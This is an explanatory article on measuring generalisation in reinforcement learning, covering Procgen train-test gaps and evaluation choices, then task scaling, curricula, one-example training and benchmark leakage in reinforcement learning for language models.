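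The ordinary train-test gap would not show this benefit of an explicit curriculum. On new levels from the training generator, where 99 mazes in 100 have the cheese in the corner, an agent that always goes to the corner scores almost as well as one that looks for the cheese.

### Reading the three scores together

Three scores are therefore more informative than a gap: the return on the training levels, on new levels from the same generator, and on levels from a changed generator. In the table, "low" means close to random or blind play, and "high" means close to the best possible score.

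| Training levels | New levels | Changed generator | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | Memorisation of too few levels | Add levels with the same step budget |
| Low | Low | Low | Rewards too rare, network too small or run too short | Add easier levels, then try a larger network or a longer run |
| Medium | Medium | Medium or low | General skill that is still incomplete | Train longer on the same levels, and separately add more levels |
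| High | High | Low | Reliance on a shared pattern, or harder levels | Watch what the agent does, and train another agent on the changed levels |
| High | High | High | Skill that survives this change | Change something else |

These causes are only the most likely ones, and evaluation mistakes can produce several of the same patterns. For language models, test questions that leaked into the training data can bring the test score close to the training score.

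The third row describes the CoinRun-Platforms agents trained on 25,600 levels, which had no train-test gap but still scored well below the best score. Training longer is a separate check from adding levels, because only a longer run on the same levels can show whether the agents had stopped improving or were learning slowly.

The second check in the fourth row shows whether the changed levels are simply harder. The Zelda results include this check. Agents trained on generated levels scored −0.62 on the designed level 4, but agents trained on that level scored 5.93, so a much better score was possible. In Frogs, the agents that won 57% of the hard generated levels won none of the five designed ones. Justesen and colleagues didn't train any agents on the designed Frogs levels, and they say it is not exactly clear why the agents failed. One of those levels has a river on the starting row, which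 their generator never produces, but the other four resemble some of the generated levels.

The 2025 study of regret faced the same difficulty because some of its test levels were impossible to solve. It used agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the standard for what an agent could achieve. A low score relative to that standard means that the agent learned the wrong behaviour, not that the test was too hard.

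## How the choice of evaluation changes the reported gap

Most papers that report a train-test gap don't give a reference point for judging whether a score is high or low. Keshari proposes a simple one, the random floor, defined as the average return of an agent that picks each action uniformly at random on the levels used to evaluate the trained agent. It takes minutes to measure, and in several games it changes what the gap appears to mean.

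The study is a preprint from September 2026 by one independent researcher, and nobody seems to have replicated it yet. It covers eight of the 16 Procgen games in easy mode. In each game, six PPO agents trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps, about a third of the recommended 25 million. On Procgen's normalised scale, where 1 is roughly the best possible score, they averaged 0.25 on training levels and 0.19 on new ones. With better-trained agents, some of the evaluation choices below might change the reported gap less.

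### Why both sets of levels need a floor

One random set of levels can be easier than another, especially if the sets are small. In Heist, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the test levels, a gap of 0.39. The trained agents' gap was 1.54, so about a quarter of it could come from the difference in level difficulty. In CoinRun, the test levels were easier for random play, at 3.28 against 2.94 on the training levels. Subtracting the random-play return on each set from the trained agents' return on that set increases their gap from 0.02 to 0.36.

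These corrections are rough. Each of the four floors has a standard error of about 0.24, so both differences could be due to chance. Random play is also a poor guide to how hard a level is for a trained agent. But without both floors, a reader can't tell whether the two sets were equally hard.

The floor, random play, is also easy to beat. It earns 0.47 on Dodgeball's test levels. Keshari's six agents all scored higher on those levels, but their average of 1.09 was below the 1.5 earned in Dodgeball by a policy that Cobbe and colleagues trained without a view of the screen.

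### Sampled and most probable actions

During training, a PPO agent picks each action at random, using the probabilities that its network outputs. In a test, it can do the same or always take the most probable action, which researchers call greedy evaluation. The agent behaves nearly the same way under both rules if one action has almost all the probability, but otherwise its behaviour can differ greatly.

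In Miner, Keshari tested the same trained networks on the same levels under both rules.

| How the agent acts | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples its actions | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 |
| Takes the most probable action | 1.21 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Random play | 1.24 | 1.17 | 0.07 |

On new levels, the agents score about five times the floor when they sample their actions, but all six score below the floor when they act greedily. The train-test gap is less than half as large with greedy actions, but only because the agents then play badly on training levels too. A researcher who judged generalisation by the gap alone would therefore prefer the greedy agents.

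Greedy evaluation doesn't always lower the score. In FruitBot, a game about steering through gaps in walls and collecting fruit, greedy agents scored 25.79 on new levels, compared with 22.89 for sampling agents, and did better in all six runs. In StarPilot, the difference was within the noise. So no single correction factor converts one kind of score into the other.

A greedy agent without memory can get stuck repeating a mistake, as the DQN agent did in the guessing task, and then do worse than random play. Ghosh and colleagues also give a theoretical example in which the goal is at one of two places and the agent doesn't know which. An agent that always takes the same path to one of them finds the goal half the time, so its expected return is about half that of a policy that tries both places.

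Keshari considers this explanation plausible but didn't isolate its effect. Another possible explanation is that some of Procgen's 15 actions are duplicates, which split the probability of a single move. In Miner, three actions move the player left. If each has a probability of 20% and digging upwards has 25%, the greedy agent goes up even though the total probability of moving left is 60%. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the largest total. The Miner score on new levels was then 0.47, no better than before, so duplicates are probably not the main cause. The grouping was imperfect, though, because two actions can have the same effect in one situation and different effects in another.

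Duplicate actions also make an agent look more undecided than it is. Researchers sometimes judge whether training has worked by entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads probability over its actions. About two-thirds of the entropy of Keshari's Miner agents came from spreading probability over actions with identical effects. Their total entropy was 77% of the maximum, which could otherwise suggest that they had learned little.

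### What twelve codebases do

Keshari also read the evaluation code released with twelve Procgen projects between 2019 and 2025. Eleven of the projects test agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their PPO-style agents. The twelfth trains on the full range of levels and has no held-out test.

Only two of the eleven explicitly set the rule for choosing actions in the code that runs the test. Of the other nine, three rely on a default setting and six reuse the code that samples actions during training. Sampling is a reasonable choice, since it tests the policy that PPO trained, but authors who never made the choice are unlikely to mention it in their paper.

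The eleven include the code for Procgen, for Prioritized Level Replay and for Raileanu and Fergus's method with separate networks, so most of the Procgen results described earlier probably come from sampled actions. The audit can't confirm this because it covers released code, not the published numbers. Keshari doesn't claim that any of those numbers are wrong.

Evaluation methods differ in other fields. In their 2026 navigation study, Jestel and colleagues switched off the random variation in the robot's actions during testing. For DQN and similar agents, training produces the greedy policy.

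### A gap that grows with training

Keshari trained agents for 25 million steps in three games, including the Heist agents described earlier. The table shows average returns with sampled actions, and gaps computed from unrounded scores.

| Game | Steps | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 8 million | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| Heist | 25 million | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
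| FruitBot | 8 million | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 |
| FruitBot | 25 million | 26.88 | 20.96 | 5.92 |
| StarPilot | 8 million | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 |
| StarPilot | 25 million | 29.98 | 27.87 | 2.11 |

Heist gives 10 points for a completed level and nothing otherwise. The longer-trained agents completed about 69% of their training levels but only 30% of new levels, where random play completed about 32%. The train-test gap grew by 2.40 points because what the agents learned helped on the 200 training levels but apparently not on new ones.

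The gap grew in all three games, but the test return hardly changed in Heist, fell by about 2 points in FruitBot and rose by 9.5 in StarPilot. A growing gap therefore doesn't show that further training is making an agent worse at new levels.

The number of steps may not be the only cause of these changes. The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so the network learned from larger batches and had about 381 rounds of updates, compared with 1,953 in the shorter runs.

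### Fixed checkpoints and running averages

Testing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network at one point in training, measures a single policy. Six of the codebases in the audit instead test the agent throughout training, without updating it on the test levels, and report the average of recent episodes, which come from several versions of the policy.

Suppose an agent's training return rises steadily from 6 to 8 while the average is being collected, and its test return stays at 5. The running averages give a gap of 2, but the final agent's gap is 3. If the test return were also rising, both averages would lag behind the final agent, and their errors would partly cancel in the gap. The errors would not cancel if the training score were a running average and the test score came from the final checkpoint, but Keshari found no codebase that mixed the two methods.

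Running averages smooth out fluctuations, which can be large. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the return of a typical DQN run had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints, depending on the task and the version of DQN. Scoring only the last checkpoint made the differences between runs look larger. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints is a sensible compromise if the paper reports doing so.

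Reporting the best score reached during training is harder to defend. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that on a set of Atari games this practice had made one algorithm appear better than another when the reverse was probably true. It can also make a train-test gap look smaller than it is, because picking the checkpoint with the best test score favours lucky test results. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, avoids this by choosing checkpoints on one set of mazes and reporting scores on another.

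### Raw and normalised returns

Procgen games use different scales, so raw gaps from two games aren't comparable. Cobbe and colleagues convert each return R to a normalised return:

R<sub>norm</sub> = (R − R<sub>min</sub>) / (R<sub>max</sub> − R<sub>min</sub>)

R<sub>min</sub> is the score of a policy that receives no screen input. R<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible score in games where that could be calculated. For StarPilot and FruitBot, it is the score PPO reached after 8 billion steps. The constants differ between easy and hard mode, so using the wrong mode's constants changes the result.

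Subtracting one normalised return from another cancels R<sub>min</sub>, so the normalised gap is the raw gap divided by R<sub>max</sub> − R<sub>min</sub>. For Keshari's agents at 25 million steps, normalising reverses the order of the two games with the largest gaps.

| Game | Raw gap | R<sub>max</sub> − R<sub>min</sub> | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 5.92 | 33.9 | 0.17 |
| Heist | 3.94 | 6.5 | 0.61 |
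| StarPilot | 2.11 | 61.5 | 0.03 |

Because R<sub>min</sub> cancels in the subtraction, the normalised gap doesn't show whether the agent is near chance, but the two normalised returns do. In Heist, they are 0.53 on training levels and −0.08 on new ones, so the agents did slightly worse on new levels than the policy that gets no visual input.

Many Procgen papers divide each game's score by PPO's score instead of normalizing by the game's minimum and maximum, and this can let a single game dominate the average. For instance, Prioritized Level Replay nearly tripled the test return in BigFish, and that game accounts for about 12 of the 28 percentage points in the method's average gain. On Procgen's own scale, which uses the minimum and maximum, the BigFish score rises from 0.07 to 0.25. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that scale for this reason.

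### How many runs and levels

Two training runs with the same settings can produce quite different agents, because the network's starting weights and the agent's early actions are random. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. In one task, 30% of the runs failed, and these runs fell outside the range usually reported, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation.

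If 30% of training runs fail, a set of three runs would include no failures about a third of the time. Failed runs have train-test gaps near zero, so they can lower the average gap even when no agent generalises better.

Three runs can also give similar results by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports two tasks where this happened with the first three runs, so the confidence interval was narrower than with 20.

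Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) covers reinforcement learning for language models. According to it, if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two methods takes 16 runs of each. A 2-point difference takes about 99. Most of the Procgen results described earlier come from three to ten runs per game.

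Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed published Procgen comparisons that used ten runs per game. They estimated the probability that a new method would beat the earlier one in a randomly chosen game. For several claimed improvements, this probability was only 50–70%, where 50% means no advantage. The measure ignores the size of the improvement, so a method could still be much better in a few games.

More runs don't make up for having too few test levels. Reveron-Fonseca trained agents to pick up a ball in small grid mazes and separated the sources of variation in their success rates. For n runs tested k times on each of m mazes, the variance of the average success rate, as an estimate for mazes in general, is

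V<sub>run</sub>/n + V<sub>maze</sub>/m + V<sub>run×maze</sub>/(nm) + V<sub>chance</sub>/(nmk)

V<sub>run</sub> measures how much runs differ in overall performance, and V<sub>maze</sub> measures how much mazes differ in difficulty for all agents. V<sub>run×maze</sub> measures how much some mazes suit particular runs better than others, and V<sub>chance</sub> measures the luck in a single attempt. Adding runs shrinks every term except V<sub>maze</sub>/m. For the simpler of the two agents, V<sub>maze</sub> was about 0.091, so with 64 test mazes the 95% margin of error stays above 7 percentage points however many runs there are. Reducing it to 5 points would take at least 140 mazes.

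Those figures come from one small task, but the same problem affects any test on a small, fixed set of levels. Cobbe and colleagues largely avoid it by testing on the full range of Procgen levels, so almost every episode uses a new one. Keshari used 100 test levels and drew episodes from them three times. In Heist, the difference in test return between two types of network had a p-value of 0.028 on one draw and 0.27 on another, so a researcher with only one draw could have reported a significant difference or none.

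Yes-or-no summaries are even less reliable. Reveron-Fonseca counted an agent as having learned the task if its success rate passed a threshold in two tests in a row. Retesting the same saved networks with different random numbers changed the result for 8 of 30 runs. Saying that the train-test gap has "closed" at some number of levels is also a yes-or-no summary.

### Checking a published gap

A gap is evidence of overfitting only if the agent learned something on its training levels, so its training return should be clearly above the floor, and preferably above the score of a policy that receives no observations. Keshari's Heist agents pass this check at 25 million steps, with a training return of 6.94 against a floor of 3.54. At 8 million steps, their training return of 4.42 was not significantly above the floor after correction for testing eight games.

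The training and test returns should also come from the same version of the policy, choosing actions by the same rule. The paper should report that rule and the number of runs and test levels. If the gap is no larger than the difference between the training and test floors, or than the usual spread between runs, it may not reflect anything the agent learned.

Finally, a reader needs a comparison that shows how the test return changed, such as an earlier checkpoint or an agent trained on more levels. StarPilot's gap of 2.11 is statistically clear and shows that the longer-trained agents did better on familiar levels than on new ones. But they also scored about 50% higher on new levels than the agents with no gap, so they are the better choice for new levels despite their larger gap.

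## Whether adding tasks does the same for language models and large simulators

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), programs can generate training problems for a language model, much as they generate levels for a game, and researchers have repeated some of the game experiments with RLVR. Adding new kinds of problems raises test scores here too. It is harder to tell whether it also raises training scores, partly because a language model has already learned a great deal from text before RLVR begins.

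### Problems and tasks

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 tasks for language models, each with a template, a generator and a checker. In the sorting task, the template is an instruction to put a list in order, the generator fills in random numbers, and the checker compares the model's answer with the output of a sorting program. A difficulty setting controls the length of the list, from about 3 numbers at level 0 to about 20 at level 20. Some checkers don't need a stored solution. The Sudoku checker, for example, only tests whether the completed grid obeys the rules.

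A task of this kind corresponds to a whole game in Procgen, and a single problem corresponds to a level. Researchers can therefore enlarge the training set by drawing more problems from the same generator, as the Procgen sweeps did with levels, or by adding generators. The sweeps never added generators, because each agent trained on a single game. The robot policy that trained on four kinds of map at once is a closer comparison for adding generators.

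### From one task to 256

Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 tasks for testing, with 50 problems from each. They formed collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 tasks from the rest, each containing all the smaller ones. The smallest has only whole-number multiplication, and the next adds division, sorting and a number game. They trained four language models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on each collection under the same settings.

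All four models did better on the held-out tasks as the collection grew. Lack of data can't explain the lower scores with a single task, because the generator can produce unlimited multiplication problems. Zeng and colleagues conclude that more problems of the same kind are not enough to develop general reasoning. In the warehouse and navigation studies, too, more data from the same tasks or places helped little on new ones.

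The experiment used only one collection of each size, so the scores for the small ones depend on which tasks they happened to contain. Judging by their names, some held-out tasks are also closely related to tasks in the largest collection. For example, the test includes DoubleStackSorting and SubsetSumSequence, and the collection of 256 includes SingleStackSorting and SubsetSum, both of which are missing from the collection of 16. A larger collection is more likely to contain such closely related tasks, so they may account for part of the improvement.

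The published curves cover only the held-out tasks, so they don't show whether training scores also rose. Accuracy during training would be a poor measure, because the method makes a task harder whenever the model gets good at it. A fairer test would give every trained model the same multiplication problems. After 400 updates on 128 problems each, a model trained only on multiplication has practiced 51,200 multiplication problems, while a model trained on 256 tasks has practiced about 200. If the second model multiplied better, the result would correspond to the rising training return in CoinRun-Platforms.

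### Adaptive and fixed difficulty

Each task in RLVE starts at difficulty level 0. Once the model has made at least 128 attempts at the current top level and got 90% of them right, the top level rises by one. New problems come from the top four levels, so the model stops seeing the easiest ones as the top level rises. This is an explicit curriculum, with a separate schedule for each task.

To test it, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model with no prior reinforcement learning, in separate runs on sorting and multiplication. They compared adaptive difficulty with fixed ranges of levels 0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100. The training algorithm collects 16 answers to each problem and discards the problem if all 16 earn the same reward, because then no answer is better than the rest. The share of problems it keeps roughly measures how many are at a suitable level.

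With levels 0 to 1, the share eventually fell to zero. The model had mastered everything in the range and stopped learning. With the wider ranges, the share stayed above zero but well below the share under adaptive difficulty. On new problems from levels 0 to 20, adaptive difficulty did about as well as or better than the fixed range of 0 to 20, even though that range exactly matched the test.

The widest range is a weak baseline, at least in sorting, because many of its problems were impossible. By the generator's formula, a list at level 100 has roughly 41,000 numbers, but the model could write at most 8,192 tokens (word pieces) in an answer. The comparison with levels 0 to 20 is more informative.

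Every problem is newly generated, so a model can't gain from memorising particular ones, and its score on new problems from the training range fairly measures how well it has learned the training task. The result is evidence that a better order can raise training scores as well as test scores, but it doesn't show that adding tasks has the same effect.

A single fixed range of difficulty levels works less well with many tasks. After 400 steps of joint training on 256 tasks, the top levels under adaptive difficulty ranged from 0 to 12, depending on the task. Training on levels 0 to 20 of every task gave consistently worse results than adaptive difficulty for all four models. If a model can solve only level 0 of a task, one in 21 of that task's problems in the fixed range is at that level, and an implicit curriculum has to start from those few. The adaptive method gives the model only level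 0 problems at the start.

In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) made a smaller comparison of the same kind, using a library of more than 100 generators. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to spell words backwards. One run started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. The other sampled all word lengths uniformly throughout.

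The curriculum run learned faster and ended with a higher training reward. It also did better on 500 held-out examples, including those with the longest words. The training rewards are hard to compare because the curriculum run had shorter words early on, but both runs were tested on the same held-out examples. The experiment covered only one task and one schedule, and it didn't vary the number of tasks.

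Zeng and colleagues also trained on all 400 tasks together and tested the result on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. They started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model whose developers had trained it on about 136,000 problems until its scores levelled off. Training on the new tasks raised its average by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 hours of processor time, while further training on the old problems raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 hours. The new training introduced unfamiliar problems, more kinds of task and adaptive difficulty together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

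### The number and kind of tasks

*TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to models that read images. Its 520 tasks include finding the missing angle in a drawn triangle, reading charts, planning routes and counting objects. Difficulty has ten levels and adapts in the same way as in RLVE. Training on all the tasks raised three models' average scores on ten outside benchmarks by 2.5 to 3.1 points.

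They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, on each group of tasks separately.

| Trained on | Number of tasks | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0 | 52.61 |
| Counting | 30 | 53.98 |
| Patterns and logic | 104 | 52.76 |
| Spatial tasks | 111 | 53.84 |
| Mathematics | 131 | 54.44 |
| Diagrams | 144 | 54.59 |
| All groups | 520 | 55.23 |

The full set did best, but the number of tasks explains only part of the results. Thirty counting tasks added 1.37 points, while 104 pattern and logic tasks added 0.15. The full set beat the diagram tasks by just 0.64 points, and the table doesn't show how much scores varied between runs. The kinds of task also change from row to row, so the rows aren't a sweep over the number of tasks like RLVE's nested collections.

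The specialists do allow a rough check on whether training on extra tasks helps a model with its original ones. The next table pairs each of four benchmarks with the specialist whose training was most like it.

| Benchmark | No further training | Matching specialist | All 520 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse (mathematics) | 43.15 | 41.22 | 44.54 |
| SpatialEval (spatial reasoning) | 77.52 | 78.75 | 80.47 |
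| CharXiv (charts) | 39.80 | 41.90 | 42.40 |
| PuzzleVQA (visual patterns) | 72.35 | 71.45 | 73.25 |

The model trained on all the tasks beats the specialist in each row. If the runs were equally long and every task was equally likely, it had only about a fifth as much spatial training as the model trained solely on spatial tasks, yet it scored higher on SpatialEval. On WeMath, another mathematics benchmark, the mathematics specialist scored slightly higher.

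This is the closest result in these studies to a training score that rises with more tasks. It is still indirect, because the benchmarks are outside tests and may need skills that the matching group doesn't teach. Yang and colleagues explain the specialist's decline on MathVerse this way. Three of the benchmark's five versions leave out the written description, so the model has to read the figure, a skill that the diagram tasks train more directly.

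Reasoning Gym also found that practice carries over between kinds of task. After training only on algorithmic tasks, such as sorting numbers, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 52.9% on algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% on geometry. Training on games also raised the algebra score, but slightly lowered the score on abstract pattern puzzles. Stojanovski and colleagues didn't test whether algorithmic practice helps a model that is also training on algebra, so these results are evidence that the tasks share a skill, but not that adding tasks raises the training score.

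### Generated houses and worlds

ProcTHOR, a system the Allen Institute for AI released in 2022, generated 10,000 furnished houses for training simulated household robots. Agents trained on more of the houses did better in new ones. This is the first kind of enlargement, which adds more levels from one generator.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, from 2023, is closer to the second kind. It trained in a generated 3D world where the rules and goals varied as well as the layout. It performed better on new tasks when trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on a pool of 200 million. An agent could hardly memorise each task in even the smaller pool, so reduced memorisation probably doesn't explain the difference. DeepMind also found that choosing tasks near the limit of the agent's ability, in one case with a version of Prioritized Level Replay, worked better than sampling them uniformly.

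### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found that training on one problem can work about as well as training on more than a thousand, although the results so far would suggest that one problem is nearly useless. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and on five other mathematics benchmarks.

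| Training problems | MATH-500 (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

With 7,500 problems, the average was 36.7%. Wang and colleagues chose the single problem carefully, but most of the others they tried also raised the MATH-500 score by around 30 points or more. To fill a training batch, they copied the problem 128 times and collected eight answers to each copy, so the model made 1,024 attempts at it in every step.

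Training accuracy approached 100% within 100 steps with one problem, but was still rising after 2,000 steps with 1,209 problems. Adding problems slowed this rise, as one would expect with less practice on each, and had little effect on the test score.

The model trained on a single problem eventually overfit. After 1,860 steps, its answers to that problem surrounded the correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages. Its answers to test problems remained readable, and it still solved 74% of MATH-500. In CoinRun, by contrast, agents that memorised 100 levels failed on about a third of new ones.

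#### What the model already knows

A Procgen agent starts with random weights, so everything it can do on a new level comes from its training levels. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had already learned mathematics from text before reinforcement learning, so training on one problem can change how it uses that knowledge without adding much to it.

One of the most effective training problems is to find the wind speed that exerts a certain pressure on a sail. The model could already carry out every step except the last, a cube root, with high probability. Before training, it answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. The answer key lists 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate, so the model earned a reward about once in 16 attempts. By contrast, PPO agents trained on a single hard Procgen level never earned a reward and learned nothing.

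Wang and colleagues then kept this problem but changed the training signal. The table shows the best MATH-500 score each run reached at any point.

| Training signal | Best MATH-500 score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8 |
| Reward for the answer in the key, 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Reward for a wrong answer, 4 | 57.0 |
| Reward for an answer the model doesn't give, 929725 | 64.4 |
| No reward, only a bonus for varied output | 63.4 |

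A bonus for varied output raised the score by 27 points from 36.0, even though it gave the model no information about which answers were right. The run with 929725 is much the same experiment, because the model never earned the reward and only the bonus had an effect. Adding the reward for a plausible answer raised the score by about another 10 points. With that reward alone, the score reached 71.8%, almost as high as with both, so the two contributions overlap.

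Part of the improvement comes from fixing the form of the answers. Before training, the model responded to one test problem by repeating a stray formatting word and never reached a final answer. A model that learns to finish its solutions will score higher without knowing any more mathematics. Wang and colleagues say that format may account for most of the gain from some training problems and a similarly large part of the gain from the full set, though training on the sail problem brought a clear further improvement.

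Other models gained less from one problem. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from a different developer, rose from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH-500 with one problem, and to 43.2% with all 1,209. A model that had already learned to write long solutions from another model's examples gained more from additional problems. Its average over the six benchmarks rose from 37.4% to 44.3% with one problem, 46.8% with four and 47.9% with 16. This fits the idea that one problem is enough to correct a model's habits, and that more problems help once those habits are corrected.

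These experiments don't contradict RLVE. Wang and colleagues added problems from much the same field and tested the model on mathematics, where it was already strong. Zeng and colleagues added new kinds of task and tested on others the model had not trained on.

### Leaked test problems

A game generator can produce new levels on demand, but a published mathematics benchmark is a fixed list of questions, and copies circulate on the web. If a developer's training text includes the questions and answers, the test measures recall as well as skill. It then resembles the old Atari benchmark, in which agents trained and tested on the same game.

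*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models had memorized benchmark problems by giving them the first 60% of each problem and checking whether they could supply the rest word for word. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly and correctly answered 53.6% from the partial text alone. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%, about the same as Llama's.

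Comparing MATH-500 with LiveMathBench revealed a fault that wasn't visible from the benchmark score alone. Difficulty can't explain the gap between them, because nobody can work out the exact wording of a question from its first half.

#### Gains from false rewards

This matters for RLVR because earlier studies had reported that even random or incorrect rewards improved Qwen models on standard benchmarks. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with false rewards, including one that marked answers right or wrong by a coin toss and one that rewarded a popular wrong answer. On MATH-500, both clearly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse.

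Qwen might have been recalling leaked answers, or it might have been so good at mathematics that any training brought out its ability. In the second case, false rewards should also help on new problems. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a generator that builds arithmetic expressions of any length from random numbers, so that no problem could have appeared in Qwen's training text. They trained the same Qwen model on these expressions with correct rewards and with false rewards.

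Correct rewards steadily improved the model beyond what the original could achieve. Random rewards made training unstable and didn't reliably improve the model, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged it. On fresh problems, correct rewards still helped but false rewards no longer did.

Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that leaked problems were the main cause of the earlier gains. But the new problems are long sums with decimals, which leave less room for improvement through better-organised answers than competition problems do. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the chat format used in the test. The untrained model already scored much higher without that format than it did with it. Leaked problems and formatting may therefore both have contributed to the earlier gains.

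#### Gains on problems that had not leaked

The two studies overlap enough for a rough check of how much leaking explains the gains from correct rewards. In the table, the completion rates for Qwen2.5-Math-7B come from Wu and colleagues, and the scores before and after RLVR on 1,209 problems come from Wang and colleagues. AIME is a yearly mathematics competition, and Minerva Math is a set of 272 problems.

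| Benchmark | Problems completed word for word (%) | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 78.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 12.1 | 25.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 14.6 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 11.0 | 33.8 |

Scores rose on all four benchmarks. The model's score more than doubled on AIME 2025, about the same proportional gain as on AIME 2024, and tripled on Minerva Math. Neither AIME 2025 nor Minerva Math shows much sign of having leaked, so recall of test questions is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Better formatting could still account for some of it. AIME 2025 also has only 30 questions, so its gain amounts to two or three more correct answers. The completion test detects only exact wording, so it would miss a problem the model had seen paraphrased.

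An old benchmark also hasn't necessarily leaked. Minerva Math is older than AIME 2024, but Qwen could complete almost none of it.

The same caution applies to the outside tests in Reasoning Gym. Stojanovski and colleagues found that training on generated mathematics tasks raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes, by 9.7 points and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's by 1.1. Wu and colleagues didn't test this Qwen model, so leaking is only a suspicion, but the difference between the two models resembles the one they found. The improvements on Reasoning Gym's own held-out tasks are better evidence of a transferable skill, because the generator made those problems fresh.
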